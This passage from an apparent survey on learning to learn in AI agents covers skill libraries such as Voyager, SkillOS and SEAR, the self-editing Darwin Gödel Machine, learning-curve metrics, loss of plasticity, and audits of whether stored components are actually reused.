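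*Voyager* (2023) used a library with a language model, GPT-4, to play the video game Minecraft. According to *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Voyager proposes increasingly complex tasks for itself, and when it solves a new one, the solution becomes a candidate skill. It stores the skill as code with a short description. For a later task, it retrieves the skills with the most similar descriptions and puts their code in the prompt so the model can call them.

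Voyager's library changes constantly, but its model weights, prompts and retrieval method do not, so *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists it among systems that do not rewrite their own improvement mechanisms. The way Voyager learns can still change indirectly, because the model reads retrieved code before it writes new code. It can imitate the style of an old skill, such as checking its inventory first, without calling that skill.

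### An agent that edits its own code

OOPS, DreamCoder and Voyager cannot edit their main learning code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that works on other people's code and can also edit much of its own learning code. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin version tests each change on coding problems.

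The process starts with one simple agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round then has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all working agents so far, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. It examines the logs of the parent's test attempts and writes a proposal for one improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code.
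4. The new agent takes a coding test, and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the test problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, while the original agent solved 20 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language model's weights stayed the same. Among other changes, the agent gained a more precise editing tool and began making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

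These changes could also improve the agent's later self-edits, because the task agent and the meta agent share their code and both can use a better editing tool. In many other designs, the two are separate and only the task agent improves.

The rise to 50 percent shows that the agent got better at coding. Learning to learn would also require it to get better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues assume that the two go together, since editing one's own code is a coding task. In support, they report that progress leveled off quickly when the original agent made all the edits. But an agent could be good at fixing bugs and poor at redesigning agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses this by guiding its search with a measure for a whole clade (an agent and its descendants).

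Parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's learning procedure are also fixed. The agent cannot change how the system picks parents, maintains the archive, or turns logs into proposals. So even a parent with excellent tools has no control over the method for deciding what to build. Hyperagents, a 2026 successor, makes the modification procedure editable.

### Skill libraries and their curators in 2026

Most recent work focuses on what the agent stores and leaves its code unchanged. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reviews 124 papers on skill libraries that change and related topics, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026. A typical skill is now a text file with a name, a description of when to use it and instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. The agent retrieves skills that seem relevant and reads them before it starts work.

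Li treats the step from one version of the library to the next as a learning rule. This fits the definition of P used here, because the rule determines what the system learns from each task. In many systems, the rule is a prompt for a language model to write down what it learned. Such prompts do not always produce anything useful. Jiang and colleagues report that on SkillsBench, a benchmark for agent skills, human-written skills raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that models wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

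Li finds that simple retrieval can get worse as a library grows. Schmidhuber had expected a similar problem in OOPS, where each new frozen program makes the useful ones harder to find. He predicted that much of the knowledge stored later would be about how to use the earlier programs.

One response is to train the *curator*, the part of the system that adds, revises and deletes skills. In *SkillOS*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, as the curator. A separate model with fixed weights, the executor, does the tasks. A standard keyword-matching formula retrieves skills for it. After each task, the curator reads a record of what happened and edits the skill library.

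A single task cannot show whether a new skill is any good, so the researchers trained the curator on groups of related tasks. Each group starts with an empty library. The curator's reward gives equal weight to the executor's success rate on the tasks after the first and to the validity of the curator's edits. It gives much less weight to useful content and a compact library. The table shows success rates for two executors on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation.

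| Curator | Qwen3-8B as executor | Gemini 2.5 Pro as executor |
|---|---|---|
| None (no library) | 47.9 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a curator | 53.1 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained as a curator | 50.7 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as a curator | 61.2 | 80.2 |

With the smaller executor, an untrained curator adds about 5 points and training adds another 8. The executor and retrieval formula stay the same, so the extra 8 points come from the curator getting better at turning experience into skills. That is a change in P, although it works by producing better components. The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because the averages cover only three runs, whose scores vary by several points.

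Some of the gain may instead come from facts that the curator learned by training on the same kind of household tasks and wrote into the library regardless of what the executor did. But curators trained on mathematical reasoning also helped with ALFWorld, which suggests that they had learned something more general about writing skills.

The curator's weights also stay fixed after training. Having a trained curator might therefore explain why one agent improves faster than another, but the change from one job to the next would come from the library.

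A curator can also be just a set of instructions. In *SkillEvolver*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a "meta-skill" that tells an agent how to write skills for other agents. For each new task, four agents try different strategies on a practice version. The system compares their successes and failures, writes a skill, and has a separate session check it for problems such as answers copied from the practice version. Fresh agents then try the task with the skill, and the system revises the skill based on their mistakes.

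On 83 SkillsBench tasks, this raised the success rate from 29.9 percent without a skill to 48.2 percent after one round and 56.9 percent after two. With skills written by people, the rate was 43.6 percent. The second round helped because it revealed faults that only appear in use, including skills that an agent never opens.

SkillEvolver is an effective learning procedure, but it does not learn to learn. It trains no weights, keeps no library across tasks and follows the same meta-skill on the last task as on the first. The researchers did the learning to learn during development, when they improved the procedure by studying two kinds of failure and adding rules against them to the checking step.

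In other projects, the system does this job itself. The framework in *You Live More Than Once* (2026) stores skills together with lessons about maintaining them, and uses those lessons to adapt the maintenance process. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), a higher-level agent combines and refines earlier instructions for building another model's context, based on how well each version performed. Both systems store some of P as text that they can rewrite after deployment.

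### What was designed and what was not

The designers of nearly all these systems wanted later tasks to go faster. DreamCoder trains a network for that purpose, and SkillOS rewards success on later tasks. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, went further and rewarded reuse directly, so reuse in their agent is plainly designed. They trained the agent on pairs of similar tasks. If it solved the second task with a skill it had written during the first, it earned a bonus for the second task, and another for the first if it had solved that too. The agent completed all three tasks in 60.7 percent of test scenarios, compared with 51.8 percent for an agent trained without a library. The agent with the library had also trained on examples from more advanced models, which may explain part of the difference.

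The details are often less planned than the goal. Nobody programmed OOPS to use the ones-and-twos program as a list of promising instructions. The SkillOS reward didn't specify general strategies, yet during training its libraries filled with advice on checking results, planning fallbacks and changing approach. The curator also shifted from adding new skills toward revising old ones. Since these behaviors were ways of reaching a planned goal, calling them unintended learning to learn would stretch the term.

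The Darwin Gödel Machine is a more borderline case. Its tests score coding and never reward better self-editing, so learning to learn is not part of the objective, but its designers built the system hoping it would learn to learn.

Learning to learn would be more clearly unintended in an agent whose library exists only to save work. The price-list agent is an example if the company set up the folder just to avoid writing the same script twice. If the agent starts every job by reading its note about printing five failing rows, it learns from errors differently, although nobody trained it or asked it to. This requires only a library that accepts advice as well as code and an agent that reads it while working. Many current agents meet both conditions, so unintended learning to learn by this route is quite plausible. The systems described here show that the mechanism can work, but none shows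 it arising unintentionally.

### Where the learning procedure can change

When a system gets faster from task to task, these are the places to look for a change in P. Anything that stays the same between early and late tasks cannot by itself explain the speedup.

| Place | What to compare between an early task and a late one |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Whether anyone has trained the main model, the curator or a network that guides the search |
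| The prompt | Which old transcripts, examples or skills the model reads before it starts |
| Stored advice | Notes about how to test, plan or respond to errors, as opposed to code that does part of the task |
| Search and retrieval | The order in which the system tries candidates, and the descriptions that determine which skills it finds |
| Library maintenance | The rules or prompts for adding, checking, revising and deleting skills |
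| The agent's own code | Its tools, the number of attempts it makes and how it chooses between them |
| The improvement loop | How the system proposes changes to itself and decides which versions to keep |
| The developers | Any prompts, checks or settings that people changed along the way |

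## Measuring whether later tasks are learned faster

An evaluator has to establish that there is a speedup before looking for its cause. The number of attempts an agent needs depends on what counts as success, so the price-list agent's drop from 30 attempts to six may not show faster learning. The first test is therefore a careful comparison of learning curves.

### Five measures

A *learning curve* plots a system's score on a task against the amount of practice it has had on that task. Write m(t) for the score after t trials. *Trials to criterion* is the number of trials that the system needs to reach a chosen score τ:

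T(τ) = the smallest t for which m(t) ≥ τ

If some runs never reach the criterion, T is infinite for those runs, which makes the average meaningless. Leaving these runs out makes the system look better than it is, so the evaluator should also report how many runs succeeded.

The *starting advantage*, or jumpstart, compares an experienced system with an otherwise identical one that starts from scratch, before either has practiced the new task:

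J = m(0) with experience − m(0) from scratch

The *area under the learning curve* (AUC) takes in the whole curve. For scores m₁, m₂ and so on, measured at times t₁, t₂ and so on, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as

AUC = Σ ½ (mₖ + mₖ₊₁) × (tₖ₊₁ − tₖ)

Dividing this by the total time gives the average score during learning.

*Forward transfer* is the benefit that earlier tasks bring to task i, compared with learning task i from scratch. One way to calculate it is

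FTᵢ = AUCᵢ with experience − AUCᵢ from scratch

Researchers often use a ratio instead, but they define it in different ways. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) compares the total reward collected up to a fixed stopping point, while *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares only final performance. Under the second definition, a system that reaches the same final score ten times faster gets a ratio of 1, as if nothing had transferred.

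These measures deal with one new task at a time. The *trend across positions* follows a whole series, often by fitting a power law to the trials needed for the i-th task:

Tᵢ ≈ a × i⁻ᵇ

If b is 0.5, for example, the fourth task takes half as many trials as the first. The trend across tasks matters because a system might improve once, from having practiced anything at all, and then stop improving. Comparing only the first and tenth tasks would not show this.

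### An example in which the measures disagree

Suppose two copies of the price-list agent work on the tenth supplier's list. One has the folder from nine earlier jobs, and the other starts with an empty folder. The table shows the percentage of rows each copy gets right after a given number of rounds of feedback. All the figures are invented.

| Rounds of feedback | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
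| Experienced agent | 50 | 62 | 70 | 75 | 78 | 80 |
| Fresh agent | 10 | 35 | 65 | 80 | 88 | 92 |

The experienced agent starts 40 points ahead and has a larger area under its curve, 350 against 319. But it needs five rounds to reach a criterion of 80 percent, while the fresh agent needs three. Perhaps an old script handled half of the rows and the agent kept patching it when it should have started again.

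Changing the criterion to 60 percent reverses that result, because the experienced agent then needs one round and the fresh agent needs two. The area similarly depends on when measurement stops. If both agents stay at their final scores for three more rounds, the fresh agent's area overtakes the experienced agent's, 595 to 590. An evaluator should therefore fix the criterion and the stopping point before seeing the data, and publish the curves along with any summary.

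### Ten visual tasks in a row

In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2019) ran this kind of test on a standard convolutional network, a common design for processing images. They trained it on ten tasks in sequence and added no mechanism for learning to learn or for preventing forgetting.

Each image showed four or five objects that varied in shape, color and texture, with ten possible values for each. A task was a yes/no question such as "is there a red object?", and all ten tasks in a sequence concerned the same dimension, for example color. While the network learned a new task, half of its training examples came from that task and half from earlier ones. The next task began once the network answered at least 95 percent of questions correctly on new images, for the new task and every earlier one.

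Some colors or shapes are easier to learn than others, so the researchers balanced the task order with Latin squares, sets of ten sequences in which each task appears exactly once in each position. Six squares for each of the three dimensions gave 180 replications. The balanced order prevents an easy task from making the tenth position look better than the first. It also provides a from-scratch comparison, because each task is the first one an untrained network learns in one sequence of every square.

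From the third task to the tenth, each new task took fewer trials than the one before, and the decline roughly followed a power law. Accuracy after a fixed 22,500 trials showed the same pattern. But the second task took more trials than the first, and learning it badly disrupted the first. A researcher who tested only two tasks would have concluded that experience slows this network's learning.

Davidson and Mozer then ran 114 replications with mixed sequences that cycled through color, shape and texture. The interference between the first two tasks nearly vanished, perhaps because the tasks relied less on the same parts of the network. The other results were much the same as before. The researchers concluded that the speedup came mainly from learning to process images in general rather than from learning about one dimension. This is plausible, but by the fourth task the network had already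 practiced every dimension once, so most of the later tasks do not test this conclusion.

The researchers call the speedup metalearning, and it meets the weak criterion but does not appear to meet the strict one. The network has no memory that carries over from one example to the next, so unlike the bandit network, it cannot have acquired a second learning procedure in its activity. It learns only by gradient descent, and the researchers kept the settings for that constant. It probably reused visual features, which Schmidhuber would call simple transfer learning.

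A comparison with the meta-learning method MAML fits this interpretation. In 90 replications, an adapted version of MAML showed the same general pattern but needed more trials than the ordinary network. It had to use half of its examples for the additional meta-training step, and the benefit did not make up for this. MAML was not designed for a setting in which a network must also maintain its performance on old tasks, so this result is weak evidence about how MAML performs elsewhere.

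### What to hold constant

Task difficulty is the most obvious confound. An evaluator can control for it by rotating the tasks through every position, training a new system from scratch on each task for comparison, or keeping one task out of the series and using it as a repeated probe. With a probe, every measurement uses the same task, but the evaluator must run it on a copy of the system and discard the copy, or the probe becomes part of the training.

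Task order can affect the results even when difficulty does not. A basic Latin square puts each task in each position equally often, but it does not ensure that each task follows every other task equally often. This can distort the results if the most recent task has a particularly strong effect. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), language models consistently learned Vietnamese better right after English and worse right after Japanese. These differences often obscured the long-term trend the study was meant to measure.

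One issue with total training is whether to count the training on earlier tasks. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* calls it weak transfer when researchers leave that training out and strong transfer when they include it. If the price-list agent saves 14 attempts on job ten after using 130 on the first nine jobs, the weak measure shows a gain of 14 attempts and the strong measure shows a loss of 116. The weak measure is the right one for deciding whether the agent now learns faster, but the company paying for the agent may care more about the strong measure.

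Faster learning may also come from the amount of earlier practice rather than its variety. A useful control is to train a copy of the model for equally long on a single task, or on unrelated tasks, before training it on the new one. Trials also need to be defined carefully. Davidson and Mozer counted only examples of the task being learned, but from the second task on, the network also saw an equal number of examples from old tasks. This makes the first task hard to compare with the rest, but it cannot explain the trend from the second task to the tenth, because the proportion of old to new examples stayed the same.

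With neural networks, the evaluator should also reset the optimizer, the part of the training algorithm that calculates each change to the weights. Many optimizers keep running averages of recent changes, which can carry over into the next task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset theirs at the start of every task, so that any effect they found would come from the weights.

An agent's compute should include what it uses between tasks as well as during them. An agent that tests ten versions of a skill overnight may need fewer attempts at the next task, but it should be compared with a fresh agent that can use the same total number of tokens on that task.

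Interface learning is easy to detect if the evaluator logs malformed outputs separately from well-formed wrong answers. If only the malformed outputs decline, the system has learned the format and little else. Hyperagents, the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, had format failures of this kind. Letting every system practice the format on an unrelated task before measurement starts removes most of the problem.

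### Higher starts and steeper curves

The shape of a learning curve gives a first hint about what caused a gain. Component reuse often raises performance at the start of a new task, because a saved component, such as a date parser, can help before any feedback arrives. A better learning procedure needs some experience from the new task, so its effect should appear as a steeper rise, as when Harlow's monkeys improved on the second trial.

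But reuse can also make a curve steeper. Davidson and Mozer gave their network a separate input for each task to indicate which question to answer. The network has not learned what a new task's input means, so it presumably starts close to chance, however good its visual features are. Once training links those features to the new question, accuracy rises quickly. Something similar happens when an agent has the right script in its folder but finds it only after an error message mentions the relevant file format.

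A changed procedure can also raise the starting score. An agent that has learned to test its script on five rows before submitting will do better on its first submission, because it learns from that test within what the evaluator counts as the first attempt. Dividing the attempt into smaller steps, such as individual tool calls, can make this learning visible.

Slopes are also hard to compare when the starting points differ. In the invented example, the experienced agent gained 30 points and the fresh agent gained 82, but the experienced agent had only 50 points left to gain. It eliminated 60 percent of its initial errors, while the fresh agent eliminated about 91 percent. The fresh agent still improved faster by this measure, though by a much smaller margin than in raw points.

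### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Ten tasks may be too few to show a long-term trend. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks and found that the networks eventually became worse at learning new ones. This *loss of plasticity* differs from forgetting, which is a decline in performance on old tasks.

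Their main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Each task was to tell a new pair of object types apart, such as cats and houses. Because the researchers drew all the pairs from the same 1,000 categories, the difficulty stayed the same on average. The networks got up to 88 percent of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers for building up features. A well-tuned network usually improved at first and then got much worse, so a short study would have shown only the improvement.

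In another experiment, the network had to distinguish more and more categories, starting with five and ending with 100. Accuracy would fall even for a perfect learner, because the task keeps getting harder. To separate the effect of earlier training from the rising difficulty, Dohare and colleagues also trained a new network from scratch at each stage. The experienced network was better at first, started to show a loss after 40 categories, and finished 5 percent less accurate than the new one.

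With L2 regularization, a penalty that keeps weights small, the network instead kept improving for at least 5,000 of the two-category tasks. Continual backpropagation, which occasionally gives new random weights to a few of the least-used units, worked best. Davidson and Mozer's network also had a small weight penalty, and it kept training on its old tasks. Either could have helped it avoid the decline, but the short series of tasks may be enough to explain the difference, since Dohare and colleagues note that the decline may not appear over a small number of tasks.

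Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the word embeddings. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of each, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, a copy of the model trained on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and the researchers then discarded the copy. They measured the area under the curve of its prediction error, so lower values mean faster learning, and reported the change since the first cycle:

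100 × (AUCₖ / AUC₁ − 1)

The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. The largest improved by more than 1.5 percent before its trend turned upward. From the turning points, the researchers estimated that the loss sets in after about

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

language blocks, where P is the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, they calculate about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That is an extrapolation to three times the size of their largest model, and some of the smaller models fit the curve poorly. The effects are also small, a matter of a few percent or less for most of the models' training. But the three smallest models also lost plasticity when the languages were mixed together throughout, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

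Fine-tuning a model on a few tasks seems to do little damage to its ability to learn later ones. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) trained a language model with half a billion parameters on mathematics, programming and general questions in turn, and the later tasks were only mildly harder to fit. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two forms of plasticity loss. A network may become unable to fit new data, or it may fit the data but fail to generalize. An evaluator should therefore check test scores as well as training scores.

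These results also show that a change in learning speed is weak evidence about its cause. Gradient descent follows the same rule on the 2,000th task as on the first, but learning is much slower because many of the network's units have become inactive or redundant. Better weights can likewise make learning faster without any change in the rule.

### Self-evolving agents on near and transfer tasks

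The problems with endpoints and order also affect agents that learn by editing their own memories or skills. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) introduced EvoPathBench, which follows such agents through a series of simulated trading tasks. An agent goes through five learning episodes and can update its stored text after each one, while the language model stays fixed. Before the first episode and after every update, the researchers freeze a copy of the agent and test it on episodes it cannot learn from.

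The score Y for an episode is the agent's percentage return, minus penalties for breaking trading rules or letting losses grow too large. Y₂ is the score after two updates. The main metrics compare these scores, averaged over many episodes.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Capability evolution gain | Y − Y of a baseline agent that stores nothing |
| State-use effect | Y − Y of the same agent with its stored text switched off |
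| Retention loss | The drop from Y₂ to Y₅ after three unrelated tasks (zero if there is no drop), minus the baseline's |
| Revision gain | The rise from Y₃ to Y₅ after the market's rule has reversed, minus the baseline's |

*Near* episodes have new prices but otherwise resemble the learning episodes. *Transfer* episodes also change how the market data looks to the agent, or which opponents it trades against. The table gives results for five methods of updating skills and for a simple alternative that pastes recent episodes into the prompt.

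| Method | Gain on near episodes | Gain on transfer episodes | State-use effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | 1.24 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| SkillGrad | 0.56 | −0.38 | 0.01 |
| SkillX | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Recent episodes in the prompt | 0.54 | −0.06 | 0.16 |

All six did better than the baseline on near episodes, but four did worse on transfer episodes. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the skills overfitting to familiar conditions. Part of the loss could also come from the interface, since some transfer episodes present the data differently and a malformed order counts as no trade. SkillBoost did best on both kinds of episode, but Lin and colleagues also developed it, so an independent replication would be valuable.

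These gains measure how well an agent performs on a new episode using what it has already stored. They are closer to a starting advantage than to a learning speed, because the frozen copy cannot update anything during the test. The revision gain is more relevant to learning speed, since it measures how much an agent improves after two episodes under the new rule. No method's revision gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A simple memory method had the highest average revision gain, but it started well below the baseline and ended just above it, so much of its gain was recovery from a bad start.

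One could test directly for learning to learn by copying an agent before the first update and after the fifth, letting both copies learn an unfamiliar type of market, and comparing their learning curves. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran this kind of test with Vietnamese.

Extra compute alone does not explain the results. SkillBoost used about 3.6 times as many tokens as the baseline, including those for writing and checking skills. But pasting in recent episodes used even more tokens, and its overall gain was slightly negative.

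Order had a much larger effect. When Lin and colleagues reversed the five learning episodes, SkillOpt's overall gain fell from 5.6 to −3.9, while SkillBoost's rose from −0.2 to 5.9. In a third order, a simple memory method beat both. This check covered only ten updates for each method and order, so the exact figures are unreliable. Even so, an evaluator who tried only one order could have named any of the three methods as the best.

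## Checking whether stored components are used and whether they help

Even when later tasks do go faster, the library may not have helped. By the tenth job, the price-list agent's folder could hold 40 scripts that the agent has not opened since writing them. The developers might still credit the folder because it was the new idea and the results improved.

An audit of the library tests that claim in four steps:

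1. Log which components the system retrieves and calls on each task.
2. Count how many components contribute to a second task, whether the system runs them unchanged or adapts them.
3. Take the library away, change as little else as possible, and compare the scores.
4. Give a system without a library the same amount of compute.

### Components that served only one task

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, audited two language-model systems for mathematics, LEGO-Prover and TroVE. The developers of both had designed them to build reusable libraries and had reported higher accuracy. LEGO-Prover writes proofs in Isabelle, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Its library holds lemmas, small proven results that later proofs can use. Its prover attempts the problems, and its evolver proves and reworks lemmas. TroVE answers math questions by writing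 Python programs, and its library holds Python functions.

The researchers counted a component that appeared in two solutions as reused once, because the first appearance is use, not reuse. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas. According to the logs of its successful attempts, 1,233 of these lemmas reached the prover, and only one appeared word for word in two proofs. The prover might have reworded some lemmas, so the researchers also searched for their names alone. That raised the count to six lemmas, each reused once.

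TroVE's libraries contained 15 functions in total, and none for four of the seven subjects. Only two functions, which test whether a number is prime or a perfect square, were reused in correct answers, a total of three times in 3,201 questions.

*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), a follow-up study of LEGO-Prover with newer models, suggests that the models could use what they retrieved. With GPT-4o mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a retrieved lemma word for word, and 47 contained a retrieved lemma's name. But no lemma appeared word for word in two proofs. One lemma's name appeared in two, but in a faulty step that LEGO-Prover's automatic corrections then replaced. The lemmas were apparently too specific to be useful twice.

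### Indirect reuse

LEGO-Prover's developers argued that many lemmas help as examples, even if later proofs cannot use them directly. Similarly, the price-list agent could copy an old script from its folder into a new file and change half of it. A log of function calls would not show this reuse, even though most of the work was already done in the old script.

To look for this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured the distance between a lemma and a proof as the smallest share of the lemma's words that would have to be deleted or replaced for the lemma to appear in the proof. Extra words in between don't add to the distance, because a lemma is usually only a fragment of a proof. For example, if a lemma has 20 words and the proof contains 17 of them in the right order, three words have to change, so the distance is 3/20, or 15 percent.

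A small distance between a lemma and a proof is weak evidence that the prover used the lemma, since any two Isabelle proofs share some phrases. The researchers therefore compared the retrieved lemmas with lemmas that the same model had written for the same tasks but that LEGO-Prover had not retrieved. Retrieved lemmas were more likely to closely match at least one proof, which is evidence that the prover used them indirectly, by adapting them. But they were no more likely than the others to closely match two proofs, so there was no sign that LEGO-Prover was reusing them.

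The retrieval logs also show an upper limit on reuse. For some problems, the system retrieved only lemmas that it retrieved for no other solved problem, so the prover could not have reused any of them, however good they were. An evaluator who finds little reuse should check for this before concluding that the components are poor.

Text comparison still misses some kinds of influence. An agent can imitate how a stored script works without copying any of it, as with Voyager.

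### Removing the library and little else

Removing the library detects every kind of reuse, provided that nothing else changes, but keeping everything else the same can be hard. For example, TroVE writes 15 programs for each question and takes the most common answer. Five programs are written without the library, five create a new function for it, and five use a function from it. Dropping the last five would remove the library but also leave only ten answers to compare, which could lower the score by itself.

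Berlot-Attwell and colleagues instead kept 15 programs, but eight ignored the library and seven created a function that no later question could use. This version did better than the full system in three of the four subjects, and the difference was statistically significant in two. In number theory, for example, it got 29.0 percent of questions right, compared with 25.8 percent for full TroVE. Geometry was the exception, but the library there contained only import statements for standard Python packages. They attribute TroVE's original gains to voting and repeated attempts.

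In one test of LEGO-Prover, researchers gave each problem its own library, so that nothing could pass from one problem to another. This version solved only one problem fewer than the original. The researchers suspect that the system's advantage comes from self-correction, since it saves lemmas that Isabelle rejects and retries them, which helps even within a single problem. The test is weak evidence because it covered only 12 problems, with two runs of each version, and so few problems offer little opportunity for reuse.

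The systems may still be capable of reuse despite these results. The researchers suspect that the questions in MATH, the dataset they used for TroVE, are too varied for reuse, and that Python's standard libraries already cover what the questions have in common. An audit's findings therefore apply only to a system on a particular set of tasks. Testing whether a system can reuse components would require tasks known to share one, and the 2025 study recommends building such a dataset.

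### Equal compute for the baseline

A library can also look useful because building and searching it gives the model more compute. The 2025 study compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method in which a model turns an informal proof directly into Isabelle. Earlier comparisons had given both systems the same number of attempts, but each LEGO-Prover attempt has an extra planning stage, and the evolver runs alongside the prover. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues used the price of the model calls as a proxy for compute. They estimated that a LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as a Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt, and 14 times as much with o3-mini, a reasoning model.

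The table shows the percentage of problems solved. In the last column, LEGO-Prover is limited to the number of attempts that the simpler method's budget allows.

| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all problems | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 (17 attempts instead of 100) |
| GPT-4o, 20 percent | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 (9 instead of 50) |
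| o3-mini, 10 percent | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 (4 instead of 50) |

With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover leads by six to eight points at equal attempts. At equal cost, that lead disappears.

Four or nine attempts may be too few for a library to become useful, so the researchers also extended the simpler method's runs toward LEGO-Prover's full budget. The simpler method matched or beat LEGO-Prover throughout. However, they could not afford to extend the o3-mini run that far, so they did not fully rule out that a library becomes useful to the reasoning model with more attempts.

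Spreading the resources used to build a library over later tasks, instead of counting them all against the first tasks that use it, is reasonable if tasks keep coming and the system keeps reusing its tools. It doesn't help when each lemma serves only one task. Reuse counts and the resource comparison are therefore more informative together than separately.

### A robot library that later tasks draw on

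Some newer systems do much better in this audit. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that write programs for controlling robot arms. After each task, an agent saves useful code and notes in a library. The agent works through several families of simulated tasks, ending with RoboLab, a set of 105 cluttered scenes in a different simulator.

Reuse is easy to count here because a program has to import a saved skill before calling it. In the first half of RoboLab, Claude Opus 5's programs imported 202 distinct skills a total of 660 times over three independent runs. That averages about 3.3 times per skill, though some were imported far more often. One agent wrote a skill for pinching a bowl by its rim, because the bowl was wider than the robot's gripper, and 66 later programs imported it. About half of Opus's RoboLab programs used skills from the earlier simulator,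 while almost none of the programs from three of the other four models did.

To find out whether the imports helped, Wang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the agent began every task with an empty library. In the other, it also began with an empty library but split its time into three short attempts and kept the best one. The second control matters because a system that merely tries more often will solve more tasks. The library's apparent advantage over repeated short attempts then has two parts:

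library − best of three = (no library − best of three) + (library − no library)

The first bracket is the benefit of one long session over three short ones, and only the second is the benefit of the library. The first can be large. On RoboLab, splitting the time into three sessions lowered the scores of three of the models by 5 to 24 points, often because a short attempt ended before the model had succeeded even once. If the library run had been compared only with best of three, that difference would have been wrongly attributed to the library.

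The second bracket depended mainly on how well a model did without a library. The library added an average of 0.9 points where a model already succeeded on more than 80 percent of attempts, 12.0 points where it succeeded on 30 to 80 percent, and 3.0 points where it succeeded on less than 30 percent. In the middle range, for example, the library raised Kimi K3's success rate on RoboLab from 30.1 to 51.9 percent. The gains were smaller outside that range because strong models have little room to improve and weak models rarely reuse what they save.

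Comparing only final scores can also miss a speedup. On tasks with hidden hardware faults, Opus reached 96 percent within 30 minutes with a library and 75 percent without one, though the final scores were similar.

The same model can do better with one library and worse with another. On RoboLab, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9 percent without a library, 42.4 percent with its own, and 60.6 percent with the one Opus had written. Sol's own library consisted mostly of recipes for locating objects, with few checks on whether the gripper had grasped anything.

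The controls match development time per task but not tokens, which are only recorded, so compute may still differ somewhat. Each condition had only three runs per model, and some runs with identical setups ended more than 20 points apart.

### Sixteen tasks and 86 unseen ones

The SEAR runs kept adding to the library. A stricter test is to build a memory from a few tasks, freeze it, and try it on others. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, using simulated customer service for a retailer, where an agent looks up orders and processes returns or exchanges. A separate agent read the failures from 16 tasks and wrote repairs, including new skills. The researchers used 12 more tasks to screen the repairs and reserved another 86 tasks for the final test.

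They tested nine versions of the memory from three independent runs. Eight raised success on the 86 unseen tasks by between 9.0 and 17.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 54.1 percent. The ninth gained 3.8 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The logs showed that the agent never invoked the ninth version during these tasks, because of a fault in how the memory was connected. With each of the other versions that had detailed logs, the agent invoked the memory on at least 78 of the tasks. Without the logs, the ninth version's small gain would have looked like the result of bad repairs stored in the memory.

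The method didn't clearly help with a similar set of airline tasks. Two memories built for that domain produced no gain distinguishable from zero on 25 and 29 unseen tasks. Success was already 73 and 81 percent, and Yu and colleagues explain that this left few failures that the memories could repair. This is plausible, but the agent also used the memories on only about half of those tasks, and a modest gain would be hard to detect with so few tasks.

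Another experiment makes it less clear that the retail result shows component reuse. Besides skills, the memory keeps a list of the customer's unfinished requests and marks one as done only when a tool confirms it. The researchers tested the skills and the list separately on all 114 retail tasks, which include the 28 used for building and screening.

| What the agent has | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
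| Neither part | 58.1 |
| Skills only | 60.1 |
| Request tracker only | 82.0 |
| Both | 83.6 |

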